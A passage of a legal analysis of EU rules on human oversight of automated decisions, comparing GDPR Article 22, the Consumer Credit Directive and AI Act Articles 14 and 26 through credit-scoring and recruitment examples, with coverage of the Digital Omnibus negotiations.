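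The date from which Article 86 applies is open to argument. It is outside Chapter III, which contains the postponed duties for high-risk systems, so on its wording it may have applied since 2 August 2026. But a deployer can argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. The exemption for older systems also appears to cover Article 86, because the exemption limits the application of the whole Act. If so, a private bank using a scoring model marketed before the deadline could refuse explanations for years.

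### Review by the lender

The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, sets a stronger rule for consumer lending. Member states had to apply their implementing laws from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages.

Under Article 18(8), a consumer has a right to human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The right applies even if the processing was not the sole basis of the decision and the lender did not draw strongly on a score. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, state a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. When a lender rejects an application after an automated assessment, it must tell the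 consumer about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

If OQ applied to TeamBank today, the bank could not send her away on the ground that its own staff had made the final decision, or that SCHUFA had calculated the score. The bank itself would have to give her an explanation and a review, and it can approve the loan. It may still know little about how SCHUFA arrived at the score, so she might also need to ask SCHUFA under Article 15(1)(h).

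The directive does not guarantee credit either. Article 18 allows a lender to grant a loan only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, so a reviewer who still doubts this must refuse again. The directive also does not specify how much time or independence the reviewer needs. Because it is a directive, consumers must rely on the national law that implements it. If a member state is late in implementing it, a consumer generally cannot invoke the directive against a private bank.

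### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws that is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026. Article 22(1) would list the cases in which controllers may take automated decisions, replacing the current "right not to be subject to" them. An automated decision could also be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

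The digital rights network EDRi, in *Beyond Simplification* (2026), objected to both changes. It argued that the first would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It expected the second to make automated decisions the default in employment, credit and access to services, and to reduce human intervention to a formality.

The first objection is partly about wording. A rule that allows automated decisions only in three cases prohibits them in all others, just as the present one does. But the change would remove the text on which the Court based its interpretation in *SCHUFA*, and a controller could argue that the legislators had meant to loosen the rule. The second change matters more in practice. For example, under the 2018 guidelines, a small lender with two loan officers and forty applications a week must consider whether the officers could decide the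 applications as effectively and less intrusively. Under the Commission's text, the lender could argue that their availability is irrelevant.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, took a milder view in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026). They welcomed the aim of clarifying contractual necessity and assumed that the Commission did not mean to change the exception itself. In their view, automation should not be ruled out merely because a human could theoretically make the decision.

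But they wanted the clarification moved from the article to recital 38, so that nobody would think a contract was enough by itself. They also proposed that Article 22(1) should state that a decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies, and that the recital should confirm that individuals can still invoke this rule as a right.

The Commission's recital would require a controller to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. The EDPB and EDPS also asked for the comparison to include non-automated solutions, which would require the small lender to compare its software with its loan officers. The lender could still argue that officers who take three days are less effective than software that takes three seconds, because neither version specifies whether speed and cost count towards effectiveness.

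In the Council, the member states moved away from the Commission's version early. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the structural change to Article 22. The presidency, which chairs the negotiations, explained its second draft in a note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the European Union, 2026). The draft kept Article 22 as a right and preserved the prohibition with limited exceptions. Recital 38 would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it. The note mentions no duty to compare the software with a human alternative.

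In its revised draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Council of the European Union returned to the words "right not to be subject to" instead of adopting the authorities' more explicit ban. This leaves the text that the Court interpreted in *SCHUFA* largely intact. The Council also kept the individual review right and the rule on sensitive data, under new paragraph numbers. The dispute is therefore about when a controller may automate a decision, and its outcome would change little for a person who asks for review afterwards.

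The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The public debate has focused on other parts of the package. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not automated decisions.

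The spring drafts are an imperfect guide to the October position because some provisions changed in between. The April draft dropped a proposed article on using personal data to develop and operate AI, but the October text contains one again, as Cornelißen describes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

The European Parliament has not adopted a position, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. Both Rudl and Cornelißen give February 2027 as the expected date. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which noyb analysed for its *Ranking* of who in the Parliament defends privacy. Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. On the proposal's first anniversary, a coalition including the French human rights league LDH urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition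 lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

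## What providers must build and deployers must staff

The individual review right applies after a decision has gone against someone. The AI Act's oversight duties begin earlier, when the system is designed, and are divided between the organisation that builds the system and the organisation that uses it.

In an invented example, a software firm develops software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and sells it to a supermarket chain, whose two recruiters use it. The software is a high-risk system because Annex III covers recruitment and the software profiles applicants. The software firm is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

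### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). If a hiring system showed recruiters only a ranked list of names, they would have nothing to check the ranking against, so the provider should at least show them each CV and some explanation of the score. The provider must build this in before it sells the system, when it does not yet know how busy its customers' recruiters will be.

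Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so the overseer serves as a last safeguard.

The same paragraph covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Recruiters who sort applicants by score and open only the top twenty CVs may be ignoring the instructions, but any software firm could predict that some will. The aims of oversight do not include preserving the overseers' own skills, so if a recruiter gradually forgets how to judge a CV, this matters under Article 14 only if it puts applicants at risk.

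Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software firm could hide each score until the recruiter has noted her own view of the CV. It could instead leave the screen unchanged and say in the instructions that recruiters should read the CV first. A recruiter in a hurry can ignore an instruction more easily than she can get round a hidden score, but Article 14 does not give built-in measures priority.

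Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do:

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the recruiters |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | They know that the software often misreads CVs laid out in two columns |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds them that people tend to follow the score |
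| (c) Interpret the output correctly | They know that a score of 60 is not a 60% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | They can invite an applicant who scored 20 |
| (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | They can halt the scoring and process applications by hand |

The provider must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs every measure. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, criticise the list for mixing concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limits. They also point out that it never mentions the system's input. If the software loses the second page of a CV, a recruiter who interprets the score correctly will still be misled unless she can see what the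 software read.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU rule that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The clause was in the Commission's first draft of April 2021, but the drafting history barely explains it. The fullest explanation they found is in an opinion of the European Parliament, which warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment and miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The final recitals do not repeat this warning.

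Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could apply in many cases.

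A second check adds more when it is independent of the first. Suppose each checker misses one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they both trust the same "98% similar" label, or one can see that the other has already confirmed the match, they will both miss closer to one in ten.

Article 14 does not require a human to confirm the output of any other high-risk system before the deployer acts on it. Under Article 14 alone, the supermarket chain could reject an applicant because of her score without anyone looking at her CV, although Article 22 of the GDPR may forbid it.

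### The deployer's duties

Article 26(2) requires the supermarket chain to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act defines none of these terms. A competent recruiter presumably knows what makes a good shift manager, and her training should teach her where the software tends to go wrong. She has authority if she can invite a low-scoring applicant without asking her manager. Support would include enough time to review each application, although the article does not mention time.

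*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has ever overridden a score or what would happen to her if she did.

Deployers must also use the system according to the provider's instructions (Article 26(1)). Article 26(3), reprinted in rgpd.com's *Article 26*, leaves them free to organise their own resources when they implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the software firm tells its customers to allow "sufficient time" for each CV, the supermarket chain largely decides how long that is.

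Deployers must monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. A bank meets the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. Deployers must also keep any system-generated logs they control for at least six months.

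These logs may contain little about the overseers. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the system to record who verified each match. For other high-risk systems, it requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor operation, but it does not expressly include the human's final decision. The supermarket chain could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still not know its override rate.

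**The fundamental rights impact assessment** under Article 27 applies to fewer organisations. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry one out before they first use most Annex III systems. Any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, must also do so. A city council that bought the recruitment software would need an assessment, but the supermarket chain would not.

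Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows what the assessment must contain and what the 2026 amendment changed. The council would have to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer;
- how it will implement human oversight;
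- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. It can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider, and must update the assessment if it finds that something has changed. The duty therefore makes an organisation describe its oversight before it starts using the system, but does not require a later check that the recruiters work as described. The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets deployers refer to or copy from a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR instead of writing the same analysis twice, but a council could then copy from a document that contains little about oversight.

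The **AI literacy** duty in Article 4 is the broadest of these duties, because it applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the system's risk class. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace it with a duty on itself and the member states to foster AI literacy. The Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and kept a duty on companies, reworded in terms of "support". The final text follows the Parliament's version almost word for word, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

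The European Union explained in its recitals that a strict duty to ensure sufficient AI literacy did not suit every type of company and burdened small ones in particular. Companies must still consider their employees' experience and training, the context of use and the people on whom they will use the system. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

Article 4 now requires only supporting measures, but the amendment left Article 26(2) unchanged, so companies must still ensure that the people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training. The supermarket chain might satisfy Article 4 by offering its recruiters a course they never attend, but it would still breach Article 26(2) if they lacked the necessary training.

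Breaches of Article 14 or Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Act sets no such EU-wide maximum for breaches of Article 27 or Article 4, and those penalties depend on national law.

### What "effective" could mean

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system but does not define the word. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, start from the aim in the second paragraph, the reduction of risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if there is something she can do about it, she knows what that is, she is able to do it and she wants to. They turn this into four conditions, which a recruiter could meet or fail as follows:

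- She has *causal power* if her intervention can change what happens to the applicant. An override button gives her none if store managers interview only high scorers anyway.
- She has *epistemic access* if she knows enough about the system, the applicant and her own options to recognise a problem and choose a remedy.
- She has *self-control* if she can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can deprive her of this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
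- She has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risks. In an example from the paper, a racist who oversees university admissions overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour.

The first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues describe an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much a given context requires.

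Most of Article 14(4) matches this scheme. Understanding the system and its output gives the overseer epistemic access, and being able to override the output and stop the system gives her causal power. Awareness of automation bias supports her knowledge and self-control. The competence and authority that Article 26(2) requires also match the scheme. The Act regulates conduct rather than motives, so it contains almost no counterpart to fitting intentions.

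This gap matters in recruitment. A recruiter may have to both find the best candidates and watch for unfairness. If the only remedy for an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look less suitable, these two tasks conflict, and her employer probably judges her on finding the best candidates.

Accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight. A recruiter who must justify her decisions may study the files more carefully. But if she has to write a report only when she overrides a score, accepting a doubtful score becomes easier than rejecting it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 covers how employers should design such incentives.

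Article 14(4) describes what a product must allow, while the four conditions describe the person using it at work. A recruiter may meet all four in the morning and be too tired to meet the third by late afternoon, even with the same software. A provider must demonstrate compliance by the time it sells the system, but it cannot guarantee at that point that oversight will be effective in this sense.

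### How a provider shows compliance

The provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. Small and medium-sized firms may present the documentation in a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms.

The provider of recruitment software assesses its own compliance, so no one independent has to test the recruiters' interface before the software goes on sale. According to the amendment's recitals, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses for which the Act provides for outside assessment.

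Providers can make this easier by following harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write these and publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following a standard meets the requirements that standard covers. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. Two years later, Langer and colleagues described the relevant documents, including a European "trustworthiness framework" and an international draft, ISO/IEC CD 42105, as still in progress. The standards were still delayed in July 2026, when the legislators postponed the high-risk duties.

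Even a finished standard might not settle what "effective" means. Sterz and colleagues note that the presumption is not conclusive. In a dispute, a court would have to examine whether the specific measures meet the requirement in Article 14(1). Because Article 14(4) offers so little guidance, the standards bodies may write a standard that a court finds does not meet that requirement.

**Testing oversight is harder than testing software.** One of the two approaches Langer and colleagues compare is a checklist, on which an auditor ticks items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether a stop button exists. Checklists are cheap, but a system can pass without anyone overseeing it effectively. It is also hard to know where the list should end, since it could also specify the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

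The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice errors, step in when necessary and correct the outputs that need it. Suppose the software firm gives recruiters 200 applications, 20 of which have wrong scores. On average, the recruiters correct 12 of the wrong scores but also spoil 18 of the 180 correct ones. They have corrected 60% of the errors, but 26 scores are now wrong (the 8 they missed and the 18 they spoiled), up from 20 before they intervened.

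Whether this counts as effective depends on which errors matter. If the 12 corrected scores were discriminatory and the 18 spoiled ones made little difference, the recruiters may have reduced the risk to fundamental rights. Article 14(4) names excessive reliance on the system but not excessive distrust. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers could therefore encourage overseers to reject too many outputs. That would harm deployers and the people being assessed.

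An experiment like this is also expensive and requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Its results may not carry over from supermarkets to hospitals, or from one version of the software to the next. Langer and colleagues ask whether providers would have to repeat it after every update or change of staff. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result.

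Providers and deployers may disagree about what counts as unfair, which leaves no agreed error to detect. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects four of ten male applicants (40%) and three of ten female applicants (30%). The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. A deployer may still judge the selection fair, and with so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

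EU discrimination law has so far relied less on such statistics, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law takes precedence over the provider's threshold. An overseer who accepts the shortlist has therefore not necessarily made a mistake, so her performance is hard to score in a test.

According to Langer and colleagues, almost any form of oversight could pass as compliant without concrete standards, because a company can always explain afterwards why its choice was the best option. Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a capability, but regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether the deployer has assigned someone and trained them. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest, but the distinction holds, because a recruiter with a training certificate may still follow every score.

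### Who controls the causes of automation bias

According to the psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier summarise, automation bias has many causes, most of which the provider does not control. Yet Article 14(4)(b), the only human oversight provision that names the bias, binds only the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this to product-safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product.

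| Cause of automation bias | Who can change it | Closest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| How the screen presents the output | Provider | Article 14, including the automation-bias clause |
| What the instructions tell users about the bias | Provider | Article 14, including the automation-bias clause |
| Overseers' training | Mainly the deployer | "Necessary training" in Article 26(2) |
| Workload and time pressure | Deployer | At most "necessary support" in Article 26(2) |
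| Accountability for the outcome | Deployer | None that is explicit |
| Tiredness and conscientiousness | Partly the deployer, through shifts and recruitment | At most "necessary competence" and "support" in Article 26(2) |

Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close the gap by interpretation. They argue that the competence, training and support "necessary" under Article 26(2) should depend on Article 14. On this reading, which they call possible and plausible, deployers should have to address the causes of automation bias they control, because Article 14 treats that bias as a serious danger. A deployer facing a fine would reply that Article 26 does not mention automation bias and protects its freedom to organise its resources. It could add that the legislators discussed giving users and deployers more responsibility for oversight but did not do so in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading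 makes better sense of the Act as a whole, but no court has adopted it.

A second dispute concerns how much the provider must achieve. The system has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could treat this as a duty to inform, put a warning in the manual, perhaps repeat it on the screen, and leave the rest to the user. The verb "enable" supports this reading, since someone can be enabled to do something and still not do it. This reading is also easy to apply, because an inspector can check whether the warning exists.

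Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14(1)'s requirement of *effective* oversight as the standard for the rest of the article. A provider that never checks whether its warnings about automation bias work has not shown that anyone can oversee the system effectively. On their reading, automation bias among the overseers could itself be evidence of a breach. The structure of the article supports them, because Article 14(4) lists the five abilities overseers must have "for the purpose of" implementing the first three paragraphs.

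A pure standard of results would go too far, though, because it would make the software firm liable when the supermarket chain doubles its recruiters' workload. It seems more reasonable to require the provider to test its measures under realistic conditions and tell deployers what those conditions were. Responsibility would then shift to a deployer that departs from them. This would still demand much more of the provider than putting a warning in a manual.

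Making people aware of automation bias is also a narrow goal. A lighter workload can reduce the bias without raising awareness of it, and an exhausted recruiter may know about the bias and still follow the score. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with what reduces the bias. A standard could, for example, include a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. Laux and Ruschemeier think testing each oversight arrangement might be the best method, but they expect little enthusiasm for requiring it for all high-risk systems.

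Automation bias would be hard to prove on any of these readings. A single decision rarely reveals it, so the evidence has to come from a series of decisions, as it did with the lenders in *SCHUFA*. Re-creating the working conditions in an experiment would usually be too expensive for a court case, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses. An expert could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for how long they spent on each decision.

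### From design to daily use

Suppose the software firm takes its duties seriously. Its screen shows the CV next to the score, displays a warning about automation bias and lets a recruiter override a score with one click. The firm tests the screen with recruiters who have ten minutes for each application, and they catch most of the errors the firm planted. It then documents the results, assesses its own compliance and puts the software on the market.

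The supermarket chain gives both recruiters a day of training and full authority to override. In March each handles about 45 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or about ten minutes each. One day a recruiter notices that an experienced warehouse manager has a score of 15 because the software misread his two-column CV. She corrects the score and invites him.

In November the chain hires for Christmas. The software, the training and the recruiters' authority are the same as in March, but each recruiter now receives 300 applications a day, which leaves ninety seconds per application. The recruiters therefore sort the list by score and open only the CVs at the top. Another warehouse manager with a two-column CV also scores 15. Nobody opens his application, and he receives a rejection.

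If Article 14 requires only a notice, the software firm has complied, because its warning was on the screen all along. If Article 14 requires results, compliance depends on what the firm should have foreseen. Supermarkets hire more people before Christmas every year, so a firm that sells to them could have planned for the increase, for instance by making the software flag CVs it had trouble reading. Sterz and colleagues recommend such preselection because it leaves overseers with fewer outputs to check.

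The supermarket chain has probably broken Article 26(2), since ninety seconds per application is hard to describe as the necessary support. But the article sets no minimum time, and the chain could argue that the recruiters were free to open any CV they wanted. The case would be much clearer if the firm's instructions had required ten minutes per application as an oversight measure, because the chain would then have broken Article 26(1) as well. It could have chosen to use more recruiters or extend the hiring period, but its freedom to organise its resources would not have let it ignore the requirement.

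The provider can therefore make its customers' vague duty precise by writing precise instructions, but it has a commercial reason not to. A supermarket chain that wants to save recruiters' time will prefer a rival product whose instructions require only "sufficient time". A harmonised standard could remove the advantage of vague instructions by requiring every provider to state the workload at which it tested human oversight of its system.

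## The same decision under both laws

A bank, an employer or a welfare office can owe duties for a single decision under both laws, only one, or neither. The table compares Article 22 of the GDPR with the AI Act's oversight duties as they will apply to Annex III uses from December 2027.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An automated decision, whatever technology produces it | A high-risk system, however much or little people rely on it |
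| Duty-holder | The controller | The provider for design, the deployer for staffing |
| Beneficiary | The person the decision concerns | Everyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system could harm |
| Timing | Before the decision (the controller needs an exception) and after it (review) | Before the system goes on sale and throughout its use |
| Required human role | Usually a reviewer, if the person asks for one | A competent overseer who can monitor the system and intervene |
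| Proof | The person often has to show that the decision was automated | The provider must document its design, and authorities can check both provider and deployer |
| Remedy | Human review, compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Corrective measures, withdrawal of the system, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The difference in triggers has the largest practical effect. A decision falls outside Article 22 if an employee has a real part in it. Under the AI Act, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and a provider cannot avoid it simply by requiring a human to approve each output. An employer whose recruiters carefully examine every proposed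 rejection may therefore escape Article 22 but must still comply with Article 26.

Classification also happens at different times under the two laws. A provider classifies its system before selling it, whereas the *SCHUFA* test depends on what lenders later do with a score. If a bank buys scoring software and its loan officers ignore the scores, the software is still a high-risk system, although it makes no automated decisions. If the officers gradually start to follow every score, Article 22 may begin to apply even though the software hasn't changed.

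Under Article 85 of the AI Act, an applicant who suspects that nobody oversees a system can complain to the market surveillance authority, but she cannot require an overseer to examine her file. A review under the GDPR may reverse the decision to refuse her application without correcting the fault in the system, which could then affect later applicants.

### Gates and switches

The human in Article 14 has a different job from the human whose absence makes a decision automated under Article 22. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the Article 22 role to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. They compare the Article 14 role to a switch, because that person can stop or change decisions that the process would produce without her. They call the first a "human in the loop" and the second a "human on the loop".

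Suppose a bank's software drafts refusal letters during the day. In one version, a clerk must click "approve" before each letter goes out. In another, all the letters go out at five o'clock except those she stops. The clerk sees much the same screen in both versions. But if she is ill one day, no letters go out in the first version, while all of them go out in the second.

Read literally, Article 22 is about gates, because a decision is not based *solely* on automated processing if a human had to approve it. Baum and Laux object that a clerk who approves every letter without reading it would still count as a gate. They expect more of an overseer, who must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and substantially reduce its risks. Because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system *effectively*, Baum and Laux argue that a well-implemented switch under Article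 14 may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to require.

A hypothetical bank shows why this could be true. It refuses 450 applicants a day and has one officer, who works seven and a half hours. If she must approve every refusal, she has one minute for each. If the software sends refusals automatically but first flags the 30 most doubtful ones for her, she has fifteen minutes for each and will probably correct more mistakes. However, nobody reviews the other 420, so she will not find out if the software flags the wrong cases.

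The comparison is somewhat unfair to Article 22 because it pairs an overly literal reading of that article with well-prepared oversight under Article 14. In practice, data protection authorities and courts have disregarded human involvement that was only symbolic when applying Article 22. Article 14 only makes effective oversight possible, and whether anyone exercises it depends on the deployer.

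The two laws also do not divide neatly into gates and switches. The reviewer under Article 22(3) of the GDPR resembles a switch, because the automated decision stands unless she changes it, but she reviews it only on request. The two-person check for remote biometric identification in Article 14(5) of the AI Act is a gate. Still, Baum and Laux are right that whether a human approves every decision is a poor measure of how well people are protected.

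The timing of oversight also matters. An overseer who watches decisions as they happen can stop a wrongful refusal before it reaches the applicant. One who reads the logs every Friday can have the model corrected, but by then Monday's refusals have gone out. An overseer could also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the software to refuse anyone above a certain income, which would apply to every decision without the overseer reviewing each one. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to override individual outputs, but a deployer could still organise most of its oversight as weekly checks.

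An overseer can also become less independent over time. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and has used it for so long that she has come to judge danger by its model's criteria. She can still override an alert, but the judgment she uses to do so comes partly from the system she is supposed to check.

### A loan refused on an external score

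In the first case, a credit agency calculates scores with a machine-learning model it developed itself. A bank receives only each applicant's score, and its loan officers refuse nearly everyone whose score is low.

Under *SCHUFA*, the agency's score is an automated decision, so the agency needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR and must provide human review. Under the AI Act, the agency is both provider and deployer, so it has the design duty in Article 14 and the staffing duty in Article 26. The bank owes a consumer an explanation and a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, and it also has duties under Article 22 of the GDPR if its refusals are automated too.

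The purpose of the loan can affect whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's draft treats loans for leisure or travel as non-essential services, so a system meant solely for such loans would not be high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, and a refusal can significantly affect someone whatever the loan was for.

The draft also excludes software that handles complaints about refused loans, if it does not reassess the applicant's creditworthiness. A bank could therefore use AI to sort review requests without having an oversight duty for that software, but a human would still have to carry out the reviews.

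Whether the bank is a deployer depends on what counts as using an AI system under one's own authority. The bank uses only the system's output, while the agency controls the data, the model and the settings. Article 2 of the AI Act similarly distinguishes between using a system and using its output, since it extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used in the Union.

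The Commission's draft supports this narrow reading. In one of its examples, a credit agency deploys a scoring system and shares the scores with a third party, which decides whether to grant a loan. The system is high-risk even though a different organisation uses the score. Article 26 also fits the agency better than the bank, which has no instructions for use to follow and no system logs to keep. Article 26(11) requires deployers that make decisions about people, "or assist in making decisions", to inform those people that they are subject to the system, so the legislators evidently expected some deployers to leave the final decision to others.

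But a bank can use a system under its own authority without running it on its own computers. A bank that enters applicants' data into a scoring service over the internet is a deployer of that service. A query to a credit agency can look much the same, because the bank submits a person's details and receives a number. The argument that the bank is a deployer is strongest for a lender like TeamBank, which had its own SCHUFA scorecard.

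The wider reading also avoids a gap in Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of a decision "taken by the deployer". If the bank is not a deployer, a refused applicant cannot rely on Article 86 against it, and the agency can reply that it did not make the loan decision. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in *SCHUFA* by reading "decision" broadly, and it could read "use" broadly for the same reason.

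The narrow reading is more convincing for a standard score that an agency sells to any lender, because the bank could not carry out most of what Article 26 requires. It is less convincing when the bank chooses the inputs or commissions its own model. The European Commission's draft guidelines do not settle the matter, because they cover only classification, and the Commission acknowledges in them that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

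The answer determines whose judgment the AI Act protects. On the narrow reading, Article 26 requires the credit agency to have competent overseers. They might notice that the model gives lower scores to people who have recently moved, but they would never see OQ's loan application. TeamBank's loan officers would see it and could depart from the score, but Article 26 would not require the bank to give them any training, authority or support. The agency would also have to write the fundamental rights impact assessment, although it does not know how each lender uses its scores.

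This gap is smaller if the bank feeds the score into its own AI system to assess creditworthiness. The bank is then the deployer of that second system, and Article 26 covers the officers who oversee it, but not officers who only compare the agency's score with a fixed cut-off.

### A recruiter and an AI shortlist

In the second case, a supermarket chain receives 300 applications for one job. AI software ranks them and puts 12 on a shortlist. A recruiter reads those 12 CVs, holds interviews and hires one person. The 288 applicants who were not shortlisted receive automatic rejections. The chain is the controller under the GDPR and the deployer of a high-risk system under the AI Act.

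The recruiter is a gate for the 12 shortlisted applicants, because none of them can get the job without her. For the other 288 she is at most a switch, because their rejections go out unless she looks beyond the shortlist. Baum and Laux note that a person's role depends on where one draws the boundaries of the decision process.

Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies to the 288 applicants, as it does to borrowers whom software rejects for scoring below a cut-off. The chain will usually have to offer them human review, and it might struggle to show that automation was necessary for 300 applications. The AI Act requires the chain to assign a competent overseer and to tell applicants that it is using the system, but it does not require anyone to open the 288 files.

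Suppose the chain complies fully with Article 26 and the software firm with Article 14. The recruiter is well trained, knows about automation bias and has enough time to read CVs. Yet over a year, she hires the top-ranked applicant for 57 of 60 jobs. The 12 people on each shortlist may then also have been subject to an automated decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that compliance with the two AI Act articles does not rule this out. In *SCHUFA*, the test was how far the final decision actually depended on the automated one, even if the person responsible had the power to decide otherwise. The AI Act's duties concern the system's design and the conditions in which people oversee it, and a recruiter can still follow the ranking even when those conditions are excellent.

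The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, written in 2022 when the AI Act was still a proposal, also concludes that Article 14 does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. Drawing on the Portuguese exam-monitoring case and on court cases about Dutch gun applicants and Austrian jobseekers, it argues that a decision may count as solely automated even where a human has the power and competence to make it, if the human lacks clear instructions or training on when to follow the system's recommendation.

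The figure of 57 out of 60, like the refusal rates in *SCHUFA*, is evidence of reliance but not proof. *SCHUFA* also concerned an outside agency, so a data protection authority would probably examine what the recruiter did in each selection. Compliance with the AI Act would help the chain here, because its training records, and notes on why she preferred one applicant to another, would be evidence that she had made the decisions herself. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a 2021 opinion in which the EDPB and EDPS likewise considered that qualified human oversight could help ensure respect for Article 22.

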